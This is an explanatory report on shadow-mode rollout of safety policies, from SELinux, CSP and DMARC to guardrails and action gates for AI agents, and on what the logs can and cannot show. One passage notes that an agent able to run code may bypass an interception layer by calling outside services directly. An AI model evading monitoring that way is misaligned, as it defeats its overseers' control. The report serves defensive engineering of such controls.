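# Shadow-mode rollout of safety policies, from software deployment to AI agents

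## What shadow mode is and what its log can show

Shadow mode is a way of testing a new safety policy on live traffic without letting it block anything. The system runs the policy on each request and records what it would have done, but handles the request as before. The practice developed in computer security and at large web services. Since 2025, AI developers have also used it to test classifiers that screen chatbot conversations and limits on what AI agents may do. An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, for example to read files, send messages or change records. A policy that blocks too much can lock out the people the service is meant for, and its designers rarely know how much it will block until they run it on real traffic. Shadow mode gives them a log to study before they enforce the policy, though the log is good evidence for only some of their questions.

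In this report, a safety policy is a rule set or classifier that decides whether to allow a request, an output or an action. It may be a single firewall pattern or a language model with a list of permitted topics. Machine-learning researchers also use "policy" to mean an agent's own mapping from situations to actions, referred to below as a "decision rule".

### Where a policy takes effect

In computer networking, *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000) distinguishes the policy decision point, where a system reaches a decision, from the policy enforcement point, where the decision takes effect. When a router receives a request for bandwidth, its enforcement point queries the decision point, then accepts or denies the request according to the answer. The two points may be on the same machine or on separate ones. The enforcement point must query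 the decision point even when a request carries no policy information, so that nobody can bypass the policy by leaving fields blank.

A policy in shadow mode has a decision point but no enforcement point, and where it runs limits what its log can show. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber runs around its customer-facing agents. The filter checks the user's message before the agent receives it and the agent's response before the user sees it, but it does not inspect the tool calls in between. A log kept at those two points would show no trace of a harmful tool call followed by a harmless reply. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) instead puts its check between the agent and its tools, where it can allow an action, deny it or send it to a human.

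Shadow mode differs from reviewing an agent's logs after the fact. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes checks that run before an action executes from checks that run on the record afterwards, which can detect a violation but cannot prevent it. A shadow policy at the point of interception can be switched to blocking, but an after-the-fact reviewer cannot. The paper cautions that, under either approach, an agent that can run code may bypass the interception layer by calling an outside service directly.

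### One request, step by step

Suppose a company wants to replace an old policy with a stricter one. The old policy is in enforcing mode, meaning that its decisions take effect. When a user's request arrives, both policies evaluate it in parallel. The old one returns "allow" and the new one returns "block". The system logs both decisions, the version of each policy, and enough detail for a reviewer to judge the case later. It then acts only on the old policy's decision, and the user never learns that a second policy was running. *Shadow Deployment*, from the documentation of ezrules, a small open-source rules engine, describes the same arrangement, in which the shadow evaluator processes every incoming event, stores its results separately and returns nothing to the caller.

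How shadow mode is implemented affects the counts in its log. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, offers a "count mode" in its web firewall, in which a rule records a match and lets the request continue. A blocking rule would have ended the evaluation there, but a counting rule passes the request on to later rules, which may also match it. Count mode therefore generally produces more matches than enforcement would, and adding up the matches for each rule will overestimate the number of requests the firewall would block.

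Rules that depend on past activity raise a different problem. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway that routes a company's traffic to several vendors' language models. The gateway always counts usage, even when it isn't enforcing a limit. If an administrator enables a limit without testing it first, the limit applies to everything already counted in the current window and can start blocking requests at once. The gateway's operators therefore test new controls in shadow mode or a pilot first.

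### How it differs from neighbouring methods

Practitioners use the names of rollout methods loosely. One vendor's glossary, 99helpers' *Shadow Deployment*, treats shadow mode and dark launch as synonyms. Most of the methods can be distinguished by whether the traffic is live and whether the new system's decision takes effect.

| Method | Is the traffic live? | Does the new decision take effect? |
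|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Yes | No |
| Dark launch | Live or simulated | No; users cannot see the new system |
| Canary release | Yes | Yes, for a small part of traffic and a limited time |
| A/B test | Yes | Yes, for one of the groups under comparison |
| Replay | No, stored | No |

Replay runs a candidate on past traffic. For access permissions, Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* retrieves the last 90 days of access logs, runs the logged attempts through the current and proposed policies, and reports the differences. The operator doesn't have to wait for new traffic, but the replay will miss any pattern of use that began the same day.

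A dark launch may look the same as shadow mode in the table when the load is live, but the two have different purposes. Engineers use a dark launch mostly to find out whether a new system works and can handle the load before users can see it, whereas they use shadow mode to record the system's decisions. Keeping either one free of side effects takes work. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on release engineering, describes "traffic teeing", in which a test system receives a copy of live traffic and discards its own responses. If the test system shares a cache with the production system, each can alter the other's performance. Simulated load can be worse, because on a billing system it might charge real customers.

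In a canary release, the change does reach some users. Google defines it as a partial, time-limited deployment together with an evaluation. In its example, a release that fails 20% of requests produces an overall error rate of only 1% when deployed to 5% of traffic. Google calls canarying "effectively an A/B testing process" because engineers compare the canary with the rest of the service. The two differ mostly in purpose, since a canary is meant to catch a defect before it spreads, while an A/B test helps someone choose between versions that both work.

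### Flag rate, precision and recall

The easiest number to take from a shadow log is the flag rate, the share of all traffic that the policy would block. The flag rate does not distinguish correct blocks from false blocks, which are legitimate requests or actions that the policy blocks or would block. To tell them apart, someone has to decide which requests or actions were harmful. Those decisions are also needed to calculate precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful cases that the policy flags.

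Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. The new policy, running in shadow mode, flags 500 requests, including 9 of the 10 harmful ones.

| | Harmful | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 491 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 999,499 | 999,500 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

The policy flags 0.05% of requests and catches 9 of the 10 harmful ones, a recall of 90%. But only 9 of its 500 flags are correct, a precision of 1.8%, so more than 98 of every 100 blocks would fall on someone who had done nothing wrong. Precision is poor because the base rate of harm (the share of harmful cases in the traffic) is so low that even a tiny error rate among legitimate requests produces far more false flags than correct ones.

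This is also why precision on a test set is a poor guide to precision in production. On the benchmark that Pal and colleagues built, their best configuration had a precision of 96.3%, with 95.3% recall and false blocks on 3.6% of legitimate messages. But roughly half the messages in that benchmark were ones the filter ought to block. Apply the same recall and false-block rate to the invented traffic above, with its 10 harmful requests in a million, and precision falls below 0.03%. (Uber's real traffic surely contains far more out-of-scope requests than that, so the figure illustrates the base rate and is no estimate for Uber.)

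Reviewers can measure precision directly by reading the 500 flagged requests, or a random sample of them, and counting how many were flagged correctly. *Shadow mode deployments*, a practitioner's account from 2020, describes classifiers that decided when to send customers an automated answer. The team ran them in shadow mode, had people check a sample of the decisions, and obtained values for both precision and recall "within days".

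Recall is much harder to measure when harm is rare. The missed request in the example is one of 999,500 unflagged requests, and its log entry looks like all the others. If the policy had missed 90 harmful requests instead of 1, recall would have been 9% instead of 90%, but the number of flags would have been the same, so a reviewer could not distinguish the two cases from the log alone. Reviewing unflagged requests helps, but slowly. A random sample of 10,000 would include the single missed request about 1% of the time, and even if there were 90, it would include none of them about 40% of the time.

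Comparing the new policy with the old one does not solve this problem. Pal and colleagues warn that disagreements between a shadow policy and an active one identify cases worth investigating but do not give an error rate, since the active policy may be the one that is wrong. In their procedure, a stronger model judges each interaction without seeing the filter's decision, and independent reviewers then judge the disagreements and a sample of the agreements. This greatly reduces the amount of reading, but reviewers may never see a harmful request that both the filter and the stronger model miss, because it is counted as an agreement.

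### How much a clean sample proves

If reviewers read a large sample of unflagged requests and find nothing harmful, a rule from medical statistics can estimate how common harmful requests could still be. When an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

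This "rule of three" follows from the chance that n independent cases all come up clean, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true rate is p. Setting that equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

Ten thousand clean reviews thus put the upper bound at 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the example's 999,500 unflagged requests could include about 300 missed cases. With only nine cases caught, recall could be as low as 3%. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean reviews, or 5,000 hours at a minute each. Even then, there could be about ten missed cases against the nine caught, a recall of about 47%.

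The rule also assumes that the cases are independent, which attacks often are not. One person may send the same trick in a thousand variants, and those requests are closer to one trial than to a thousand. To guard against a related problem in their test sets, Pal and colleagues keep near-duplicates and variants from one attack campaign on the same side of the split between development and validation, and they limit how many examples any one source can contribute. Another problem arises when a system stacks several filters and their bounds are multiplied. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining bounds of this kind compounds their pessimism, so the product of two 95% bounds is no longer a 95% bound.

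### The usual order of steps

Operators commonly move a policy through four steps: offline testing, shadow mode, canary enforcement, and full enforcement. Pal and colleagues follow this order at Uber and use the same frozen version of the policy throughout.

The offline test checks whether the policy handles known cases correctly. At Uber, a candidate must meet its thresholds on curated ordinary examples, attacks and a sample of past production traffic. Passing is necessary, but *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that it does not imply safe behaviour under production load or on tasks that the test left out.

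Operators use shadow mode to find out what a policy would block in current traffic and how many of those blocks would be false. Because the policy doesn't block anything in this mode, they can't learn how users would respond to a block. Moving a policy out of shadow mode is called promotion. Each operator sets its own criteria for promotion; at Uber, a human reviewer must approve every activation.

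Canary enforcement tests what happens when a policy actually blocks actions. Microsoft's cloud guidance has administrators start with enforcement off in the least critical tier. Microsoft's *Safe deployment of Azure Policy assignments* then has them turn it on for one group of resources, check that it works as expected, and add other groups one at a time. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* calls for a stop condition set in advance and a named authority that can stop the trial. It also forbids the candidate to modify itself during the trial, since the version being observed would then differ from the one that passed the test. For agents that can alter records or trigger outside processes, it suggests shadow mode or human approval may be more appropriate than a live canary.

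Under full enforcement, operators check whether the policy still works as the traffic changes. Once firewall rules have moved from counting requests to blocking them, AWS advises customers to set an alarm for unexpected rises in blocked requests, monitor the rules for at least two more weeks, and keep a procedure ready for returning them to count mode.

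## Security rules that log before they block, from about 2000 to 2015

Security engineers had separated detecting a violation from blocking it years before AWS offered its count mode. They did this because a busy server or large website does many things that nobody has listed, so the person writing a rule often can't foresee which legitimate uses it will block. Later products adopted the same separation, including the "simulate" mode in Cloudflare's web firewall and log-only settings for AI agents.

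Three systems from this period each have their own version of shadow mode. SELinux restricts what programs on a Linux computer may do. Content Security Policy (CSP) restricts what a web page may load. DMARC lets the owner of an internet domain ask mail providers to reject forged mail. Each system runs its check in a different place, so the logs reach different people.

| | SELinux | CSP | DMARC |
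|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow setting | Permissive mode | Report-only header | "p=none" |
| Where the check runs | The computer's own kernel | Each visitor's browser | The receiving mail provider |
| Who sees the log | The computer's administrator | The site's developers | The domain's owner |
| Effect of promotion | The kernel refuses the operation | The browser refuses to load the resource | The owner asks providers to quarantine or reject the message |

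### SELinux: a log on the machine itself

The US National Security Agency released SELinux (Security-Enhanced Linux) in 2000. Ordinary Linux permissions depend mostly on which user is running a program. SELinux adds a check on the program itself. Every process and file carries a label, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, allows an operation only if a rule permits it for those labels. For example, a web server may read web pages but not users' private keys, even after an attacker has taken it over.

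The kernel denies any operation that no rule permits, so an incomplete policy breaks software. O'Reilly's *Using and Administering SELinux*, an early handbook, gives the example of a newly installed application that runs badly because its policy file is inaccurate. In permissive mode, SELinux allows operations that violate the policy but writes the same log entries as in enforcing mode. An administrator can therefore observe an experimental policy on a running system without disturbing it.

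The log also helps the administrator correct the policy. Each entry records which process attempted which operation on which object. The audit2allow utility reads the entries and recommends rules that would permit the logged operations. The administrator loads the new rules, runs the application again, and repeats this until no new entries appear. The tool can't distinguish a gap in the policy from a correct denial. If an entry came from an attack, the recommended rule would permit the attack, so someone still has to judge which entries represent legitimate work.

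The denials in a permissive log can also differ from what enforcement would block. The Fedora Project, which develops a version of Linux, recommends permissive mode for gathering as many denials as possible. A program that can't open its configuration file in enforcing mode may stop there and leave one denial in the log. In permissive mode it opens the file and continues, and the log may then show ten more denials, so the policy's author doesn't have to find the gaps one restart at a time. But if the kernel had refused the first operation, the program might never have attempted the other ten, or it might have tried something else that the log doesn't show.

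The counts are unreliable for other reasons too. In permissive mode, SELinux logs each denial message only once, according to *Changing SELinux to permissive mode* by Red Hat, which sells a widely used version of Linux. A thousand attempts therefore look the same as one, so nobody can calculate a flag rate. (AWS's count mode, by contrast, overstates the blocks.) Some denials leave no entry at all, because SELinux policies contain "dontaudit" rules that suppress logging for chosen cases. The Fedora Project's *Troubleshooting Problems Related to SELinux* gives a command that suspends these rules while an administrator looks for a missing denial.

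To promote a policy, the administrator switches the machine to enforcing mode, and the kernel begins to refuse what it had only logged. At first, the mode applied to the whole machine. Red Hat's *Permissive Domains* describes the older advice for writing a policy for a new application, which was to start with a minimal policy, put the entire machine into permissive mode, run the application and collect the denials. During the test, SELinux did not restrict anything else on that machine either. Permissive domains solved this problem by letting the administrator put one process into permissive mode while the kernel kept enforcing the policy for all the others.

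### Content Security Policy: reports from visitors' browsers

In a cross-site scripting attack, an attacker gets a script into a web page that other people will open. Their browsers run it along with the site's own scripts, and it can read what they type. Stamm and colleagues proposed Content Security Policy (CSP) to limit such attacks and the theft of data from pages, according to *On the Content Security Policy Violations due to the Same-Origin Policy* (2016). By July 2012, the web's standards body, W3C, had a last-call draft of the proposal, which had been under discussion for about two years and had experimental versions in Firefox and Chrome (W3C, 2012).

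Content Security Policy 1.0 (Sterne and Barth, 2012) defines a language in which a site declares what its pages may contain, and a way to send that policy to the browser, which enforces it. The site writes the rule, but the decision point and the enforcement point are both in the visitor's browser. If a policy breaks a page for some visitors, the site's own servers may therefore show no sign of it.

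For this reason CSP has two headers (lines of instructions that the server sends with a page). Under Content-Security-Policy, the browser blocks whatever violates the policy. Under Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only, it loads the resource anyway and sends a report to an address the site has chosen. In the current draft, *Content Security Policy Level 3*, developers are meant to start with a report-only policy based on their best estimate of how the site behaves, watch the reports, and enforce the policy once they are confident in it.

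MDN's *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only*, part of a reference work for web developers, contains a small example of a report. Suppose the developers of example.com believe that their sign-up page loads style sheets from a separate server, cdn.example.com, and nothing else. They send this header with the page:

```
Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only: default-src 'none'; style-src cdn.example.com; report-uri /_/csp-reports
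```

The first directive forbids resources of every kind unless another directive allows them. The second allows style sheets from cdn.example.com, and the third gives the address for reports. But the page also loads a style sheet from example.com itself, which the developers had forgotten. A visitor's browser loads the file as usual and sends a report with these fields, among others:

```
"document-uri": "http://example.com/signup.html"
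"blocked-uri": "http://example.com/css/style.css"
"violated-directive": "style-src cdn.example.com"
"disposition": "report"
```

Despite the name "blocked-uri", the browser blocked nothing, as the last field confirms. The developers recognise the file as their own and correct the rule by adding 'self', which stands for the page's own site:

```
Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only: default-src 'none'; style-src 'self' cdn.example.com; report-uri /_/csp-reports
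```

The developers could also have kept the stricter rule and moved the file to cdn.example.com. If the report had named a script on a server nobody recognised, they should have left the rule unchanged and looked for an intrusion. Once the reports no longer list legitimate resources, the developers send the same policy under the enforcing header. From then on, the browser will block any style sheet they missed, and visitors will see an unformatted page.

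When a reported resource belongs to another site, the browser gives only that site's address and omits the path to the file, to avoid leaking information between sites. Developers may therefore learn that a page uses an outside server without learning what it fetches. MDN warns that the header has no effect unless it includes a reporting address.

The reports also depend on who visits the site during the trial, and a page that nobody opens produces none. *On the Content Security Policy Violations due to the Same-Origin Policy* cites earlier work which found that some browser extensions alter a site's policy to let in more resources, so those visitors' browsers apply a looser policy than the developers wrote. According to the paper, researchers almost all agree that adopting CSP takes a lot of manual work, because developers have to reorganise their pages to fit it. Weissbacher and colleagues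 had tested whether a site could generate its policy from the reported violations. That would save labour, but it carries the same risk as audit2allow, because a policy built from everything that happened during the trial also allows whatever an attacker did then.

### DMARC: reports from other people's mail servers

Anyone sending an email can write any address in the "From" line. Two older checks partly solve this problem. With SPF, a domain's owner lists the servers that may send mail for it, and with DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature. But a message can pass either check for one domain while showing the reader a different domain in the "From" line. DMARC therefore passes a message only if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line, either exactly or, in the relaxed setting, as part of the same organisation's domain.

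DMARC dates from 2012, according to *You've Got Report* (Ashiq, Li and colleagues, 2023). Its specification, *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Kucherawy and Zwicky, 2015), was published in March 2015 and explains why DMARC includes reports. Organisations using SPF or DKIM found it difficult to tell how well their authentication was working, and attempts to filter mail that failed authentication were typically unsuccessful. Some senders had privately arranged to exchange policies and reports with individual providers, which worked but took too much manual coordination to spread across the internet.

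Under DMARC, the owner publishes a short public record in the internet's directory of domain names. Its "p" tag has three possible values:

- "none": the owner asks for no particular treatment of failing mail.
- "quarantine": the owner asks providers to treat failing mail as suspicious, for example by putting it in the spam folder.
- "reject": the owner asks providers to refuse it.

The record can also give an address for aggregate reports, which providers normally send once a day. The reports cover both passing and failing mail, and contain message counts, the SPF and DKIM results, whether the domains matched, the policy the owner requested and what the provider did. Under "p=none", these reports are supposed to be the policy's only effect. Kucherawy and Zwicky wrote that such a policy "SHOULD NOT" change how providers handle mail. The current version of the specification, Herr and Levine's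 *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (2026), strengthened this to "MUST NOT".

With SELinux and CSP, people mostly use the log to correct the rule, whereas a domain owner mostly uses the reports to correct the mail. Failing messages may be forgeries, but they may also come from an overlooked server or an outside company that sends newsletters on the owner's behalf. The owner adds the server to the SPF list or arranges for the company to sign its messages. Herr and Levine require owners to repair all legitimate mail before moving to enforcement, and say this may take many months of reports, depending on how often the organisation sends mail. For example, a department that writes to its customers once a year may not appear in the reports for months.

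The original specification let owners introduce enforcement gradually, using a "pct" tag to set the percentage of failing mail to which a provider should apply the policy. Kucherawy and Zwicky recognised that an all-or-nothing choice was keeping many organisations from trying enforcement. With "p=reject" and "pct=20", a provider would reject about a fifth of failing messages and quarantine the rest. This resembled a canary release, but it depended on thousands of independent providers implementing the tag in the same way. Herr and Levine removed the tag, reporting that providers usually applied it accurately only at 0 and 100.

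Some forwarding services had come to treat "pct=0" as a signal to rewrite the "From" line so that forwarded messages would pass. This accidentally helped domain owners. They could compare reports from before and after setting "pct=0" to work out how much of their mail went through services that did no rewriting and would therefore be at risk under enforcement. A new test flag, "t=y", preserves this use by asking providers to apply the policy one level down, treating "reject" as "quarantine" and "quarantine" as "none".

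DMARC reports also have gaps that the owner can't close. Some providers send none, because of cost, privacy or their own rules on sharing data. Others reject mail on the SPF result alone, before receiving the message. They never see its "From" line, so the rejected message appears in no DMARC report. An owner who relies on the reports may believe that a stream of legitimate mail is small or absent when providers are rejecting it.

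Mailing lists revealed a harm that "p=none" reports could not show directly. List servers often forward posts in a way that makes them fail DMARC. If the author's domain has a "reject" policy, subscribers' mail providers may refuse the message. The list software treats these refusals as a sign of dead addresses and cancels the subscriptions, even though the subscribers neither wrote the message nor chose the policy. A "p=none" report can show the failed checks, but the cancellations happen only after a real rejection.

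Herr and Levine, the specification's editors, therefore advise against "p=reject" for domains whose users may post to mailing lists. Owners who still want it are told to spend at least a month at "p=none" and an equally long period at "p=quarantine" first, and to compare the results. The specification also says providers must not reject a message solely because of the sender's policy. The editors concede that few providers or senders take such precautions and that their advice is unlikely to change this. List operators solved the problem themselves by rewriting the "From" line, a practice the editors call far from ideal but firmly established.

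### How many rules stay in monitoring

Early measurements of CSP found that very few sites enforced a policy. *Fetch Me If You Can* (2026) summarises two of them. Weissbacher and colleagues followed the million most popular websites for 16 months and found only 815 in enforcing mode. Roth and colleagues later used Internet Archive copies of pages to trace about 10,000 highly ranked sites from 2012 to 2018. Adoption of CSP rose tenfold between 2014 and 2016, but 56% never switched from report-only mode. The 56% can't refer to all 10,000 sites, since many had no policy, but it is unclear from the summary whether it covers every site with a policy or only those that began in report-only mode. Either way, most sites that began in report-only mode never switched to enforcement. The figures are also eight years old, so they aren't firm evidence about sites today.

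*Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) looked up the DMARC records of the million most popular domains in January 2017, and *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) scanned a broader range of registered domains. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) has the newest DMARC figures, which cover 129 organisations in March 2026.

| Sample | Date | Share with a DMARC record | Share of those records at "p=none" |
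|---|---|---|---|
| Million most popular domains | January 2017 | 3.1% | 76% |
| Registered domains | 2022 | 3% | 50% |
| 129 French maritime organisations | March 2026 | 71% | about 44% |

The samples differ too much to show a trend, and the last is small and limited to one industry in one country. Still, in all three, between two-fifths and three-quarters of the owners who had published a record were asking providers to do nothing about forged mail. In the French sample, 31% of all organisations were at "p=none" and another 29% had no record, so 60% had no enforced policy. A snapshot doesn't show whether an owner is in the second month of a careful trial or forgot about it years ago. Only a study that follows the same domains or sites over time, as Roth and colleagues did for CSP, can show that a rule is stuck in log-only mode.

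Interviews with email administrators suggest that fear of blocking legitimate mail is one reason domain owners don't turn on enforcement. In *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017), one interviewee said that domain owners may worry "that they've forgotten something" and that providers will reject their mail as a result. Providers have a similar reason to be lenient. An interviewee found it easier to retrieve a message from the spam folder than to ask its sender to fix a faulty record. Whoever turns on enforcement gets the complaints about lost mail, while forged messages mostly harm the people who receive them.

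Critics can fairly say that monitoring, meant as a temporary safeguard, has become permanent for many operators. None of the three systems sets an end date for it. Until a rule is enforced, the attacks it would block still succeed, though they may be logged. Long periods without enforcement can also make the rules worse. Herr and Levine observe that years of lax SPF enforcement led many domain owners to publish extremely broad lists of permitted servers, since doing so caused them no trouble. In the January 2017 sample, 1,311 domains had an SPF record that passed mail from any server.

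Developers who respond to each CSP report by adding another server to the allowed list will eventually have a policy they can enforce without breaking anything. But an attacker then needs only one server on the list that will deliver a script of the attacker's choosing. The reports won't show this attack, because scripts from an allowed server don't violate the policy. A count of enforced policies therefore overstates how many sites are protected.

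One argument for monitoring is that the reports are useful even if enforcement never follows. DMARC reports show a domain owner who is sending mail in its name, including forgers and the organisation's own forgotten servers, and the owner can repair its authentication without ever publishing "reject". The specification recommends that domains whose users post to mailing lists stay below "reject". Another argument is that reports eventually lead to enforcement. Kucherawy and Zwicky wrote in 2015 that owners who can see the effects of their policies are more willing to use "quarantine" and "reject", and Brotman (2026) repeats the claim in the same terms in *DMARC Aggregate Reporting*. Neither document includes measurements to support it.

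This defence holds only where somebody reads the reports. Herr and Levine include that condition in their definition of "monitoring mode", which requires the owner to set "p=none", receive aggregate reports, and use them to correct its mail. A domain with "p=none" and no reporting address gets neither protection nor information, but most of the counts above don't distinguish it from a monitored domain. Even owners who ask for reports may not get usable ones, since Ashiq and colleagues found several kinds of misconfiguration in DMARC reporting. The reports are also hard to read because they are large files intended for software, and Herr and Levine recommend that owners process them by machine.

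Governments can take over some of this work. The United Kingdom's Mail Check service collects and interprets DMARC reports for public bodies, and *The Coverage Gap* (2026), a comparison of national disclosure rules, notes that the service is widely credited with the speed of DMARC adoption across the government's domains. The paper proposes a similar service for operators of vital infrastructure in Chile. It also proposes that each operator certify that it meets a published baseline or publicly explain why it doesn't, so that operators would at least have to give a reason for leaving a rule in monitoring.

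Cookies are small files that keep a user logged in, and an attribute called SameSite limits when a browser sends them with requests that come from another site. Instead of waiting for every site to set the attribute, browser makers began applying a moderately strict value, "lax", by default. *Fetch Me If You Can* also summarises a study by Khodayari and Pellegrino, which followed 500,000 sites from June 2019 to March 2021 and found that adoption of SameSite slowed markedly after the new default rolled out. By the end, only 18.94% of sites set the attribute explicitly. The default protected many of the other sites without any action on their part, but it gave them no report-only period of their own to find out what it would break.

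## Dark launches and canary releases at web companies, 2008 to 2018

While security engineers were logging what their rules would block, large web companies were developing similar methods for ordinary software. Their engineers worried that a new feature would overload the servers or that rewritten code would give wrong answers. Test environments could not easily imitate tens of millions of users, so the engineers ran new systems on real traffic and hid the results from users.

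### Facebook's hidden traffic

In early 2008, Facebook was preparing to add instant messaging to a site with about 70 million users. Chat has to show each user which friends are online, and Facebook explained at the launch that this takes more resources than sending the messages. If the servers notified every friend whenever someone arrived or left, they would have to send a million notifications a second with 3 million people online, 200 friends each and one change per person every ten minutes. Each open page also held a connection to the servers so that new messages could arrive immediately.

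To test Chat before its release, Facebook's engineers had ordinary pages connect to the chat servers, ask which friends were online and simulate sending messages, without displaying anything. This "dark launch", as they called it, began in February 2008, according to *Functional Programming at Facebook* (Piro and Letuchy, 2009). A user sent the first real message on 6 April, and everyone had Chat by 23 April.

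In February 2009, Facebook described a problem that the dark launch had missed. Browsers connected to the chat servers through load balancers, devices that spread connections across many machines. Each load balancer began resetting connections when it held too many at once, but the engineers had assumed that the devices had no practical limit. The affected browsers tried to reconnect through the web servers, which sent a burst of requests to the chat servers. The connections came back briefly, and then the cycle repeated. At first this happened only at the busiest times, but within weeks the outages were more frequent and affected other parts of the site. The engineers fixed several unrelated problems before they found the cause and added load balancers.

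The hidden traffic could have revealed the connection limit only by reaching it. That traffic represented demand in early 2008, and by February 2009 Facebook had 175 million users, two and a half times as many as a year earlier. Engineers can make a dark launch heavier than current demand, for example by opening several hidden connections per page, but they have to suspect that connections might run out. The reconnection loop was even harder to foresee because it started only after the load balancers began resetting connections.

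Another fault appeared only under sustained heavy load. The servers that stored conversations ran for months without trouble, then began to freeze after several days near full capacity because their memory had become fragmented. The dark launch had lasted about two months, which was long enough for the fault to appear, but the load on the servers had been too light.

In 2009, Facebook let its 200 million users claim usernames from the same moment on a Friday night, first come, first served. According to Facebook's later account, for two weeks beforehand some ordinary user queries also triggered "silent" queries to the new code, which exposed weak points in the infrastructure. Nobody could predict how many people would turn up, so the engineers also prepared ways to reduce the load, most of which took less than a minute to apply. They could turn off typing notifications in Chat, show fewer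 stories on each page or, as a last resort, disable the home page. More than 200,000 people registered names in the first three minutes, about 1,100 a second, and the engineers did not use the last-resort measures.

Microsoft's *Understand dark launching* uses "dark launch" differently from Facebook, mainly to mean releasing a feature to a small set of users, often without telling them, which is closer to a canary release.

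### Old and new code on the same request

A dark launch mostly tests capacity. Engineers can check whether new code gives the right answers by mirroring traffic (the "traffic teeing" mentioned earlier) and comparing the responses of the old and new versions.

GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, needed such a comparison when it rewrote its permissions code, which decides who may open or change each project and is therefore a safety policy in the sense used here. According to GitHub's *Scientist*, ordinary tests were insufficient partly because real data contains errors left by old bugs. Users come to rely on how the system handles that data, and engineers are unlikely to write tests for errors they don't know about. GitHub's engineers built a tool, also called Scientist, to make the comparison and released version 1.0 in February 2016, as InfoQ's *GitHub's Scientist Aims to Help Refactoring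 Critical Paths* (2016) reported.

For each request in an experiment, Scientist runs the old code (the "control") and the new code (the "candidate") in random order, times them, compares their results and records any difference. The rest of the system always receives the control's result, and if the candidate crashes, Scientist records the crash and continues. In GitHub's sample record, the code checks whether a user may copy a project. The control returned "false" and the candidate returned "true", so the new code, if live, would have allowed a copy that the old code refused. An engineer then has to find out which result was correct.

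GitHub's *Move Fast and Fix Things* describes one such experiment, on the code that combines two versions of a project when a user presses the merge button. The engineers started with 1% of requests to catch obvious faults, then increased the share. Every morning for four days, they reviewed the previous night's cases in which the results differed or the new code was slow. They fixed the causes and reran the experiment until it had covered all requests for 24 hours without a mismatch or a slow run. By then, Scientist had compared tens of millions of merges.

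Several of the mismatches came from faults in the old code. In one case, the new code refused to merge a file with 768 conflicts, while the old code merged it and produced a broken file. The old program returned the number of conflicts as its exit code, but the system kept only the remainder after division by 256. Since 768 is three times 256, the remainder was 0, which meant "no conflicts". GitHub fixed two serious bugs in the old software that had gone unnoticed for years. If the engineers had assumed the old code was correct, they would have built its bugs into the new version.

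Scientist also suits rules that filter traffic. Manrubia (2022), in *Changing critical code paths with scientist*, considered it a good fit for reworking the code that the HEY email service uses to decide whether to flag a message as spam, bounce it or warn about a forged sender.

### Subtracting the noise

Two identical copies of a program can return different responses, because a response may include the current time or a random number, or because the data may change between the two runs. In GitHub's merge experiment, some mismatches arose only because the new code used the file server's clock to date each merge. The engineers eliminated these mismatches by passing the same time to both versions.

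Engineers can measure noise they can't remove by first comparing the old code with itself, as suggested in the README that Debian distributes with Scientist. If two runs of the old code give different results on 2% of requests, a 2% mismatch between the old and new code is no evidence of a bug.

Twitter's *Diffy* (2015) describes a tool that sends each request to three copies of a service: a candidate running the new code, and a primary and a secondary both running the old code. The tool continuously measures how often the candidate and the secondary each disagree with the primary. If the two rates are about the same, it ignores the differences.

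Comparing disagreement rates over many requests works better than judging each request separately. Suppose every response contains a random true-or-false value. In a quarter of requests, the two old copies, the primary and the secondary, will happen to agree while the candidate differs, which looks like a bug. But over many requests, the candidate and the secondary each disagree with the primary half the time, so the candidate no longer appears to have a bug.

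A real bug makes the candidate disagree with the primary more often than the old copies disagree with each other. Suppose the old copies disagree about some field in 5% of responses, and the candidate disagrees with the primary in 7%. After 1,000 requests, chance could easily move the gap between the two rates by about one percentage point, so a gap of two points is weak evidence of a bug. After 100,000 requests, chance typically moves the gap by only a tenth of a point, so the same two-point gap almost certainly reflects a real difference.

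The subtraction can also hide a bug. If a field should be randomly true or false but the candidate always returned "true", it would still disagree with the primary half the time, just as the secondary does. Diffy also depends on the requests being numerous and diverse enough, so a comparison run on one quiet afternoon may miss behavior that occurs only at the end of the month.

### Writes, payments and messages

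Mirroring is simplest when a request only reads data. If a customer places an order and a copy of the request goes to a candidate version with a working payment connection, the customer is charged twice. Engineers can suppress the second payment or replace the payment company with a stand-in that always returns "approved", but then the candidate's code for declined cards never runs. Google notes the same trade-off for artificial load, where avoiding dangerous operations leaves part of the system untested. The trade-off also applies to AI agents, whose testers may have to simulate the results of tool calls.

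GitHub warns against using Scientist on code with side effects, such as a candidate that writes to the same database as the control or clears a shared cache, and says it uses the tool only on read operations. The merge experiment came close to breaking this rule because both versions built a merged result, but the application received only the old version's. Twitter's Diffy ignores POST, PUT and DELETE requests, which normally create, change or delete data, unless an operator enables them.

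For changes that involve writing data, the Scientist README recommends writing to the old and new systems at the same time, then using Scientist to compare them later, when the data is read. Engineers also need scripts to find and repair inconsistencies. The README advises them to keep writing to both systems until well after the switch, in case they need to return to the old one.

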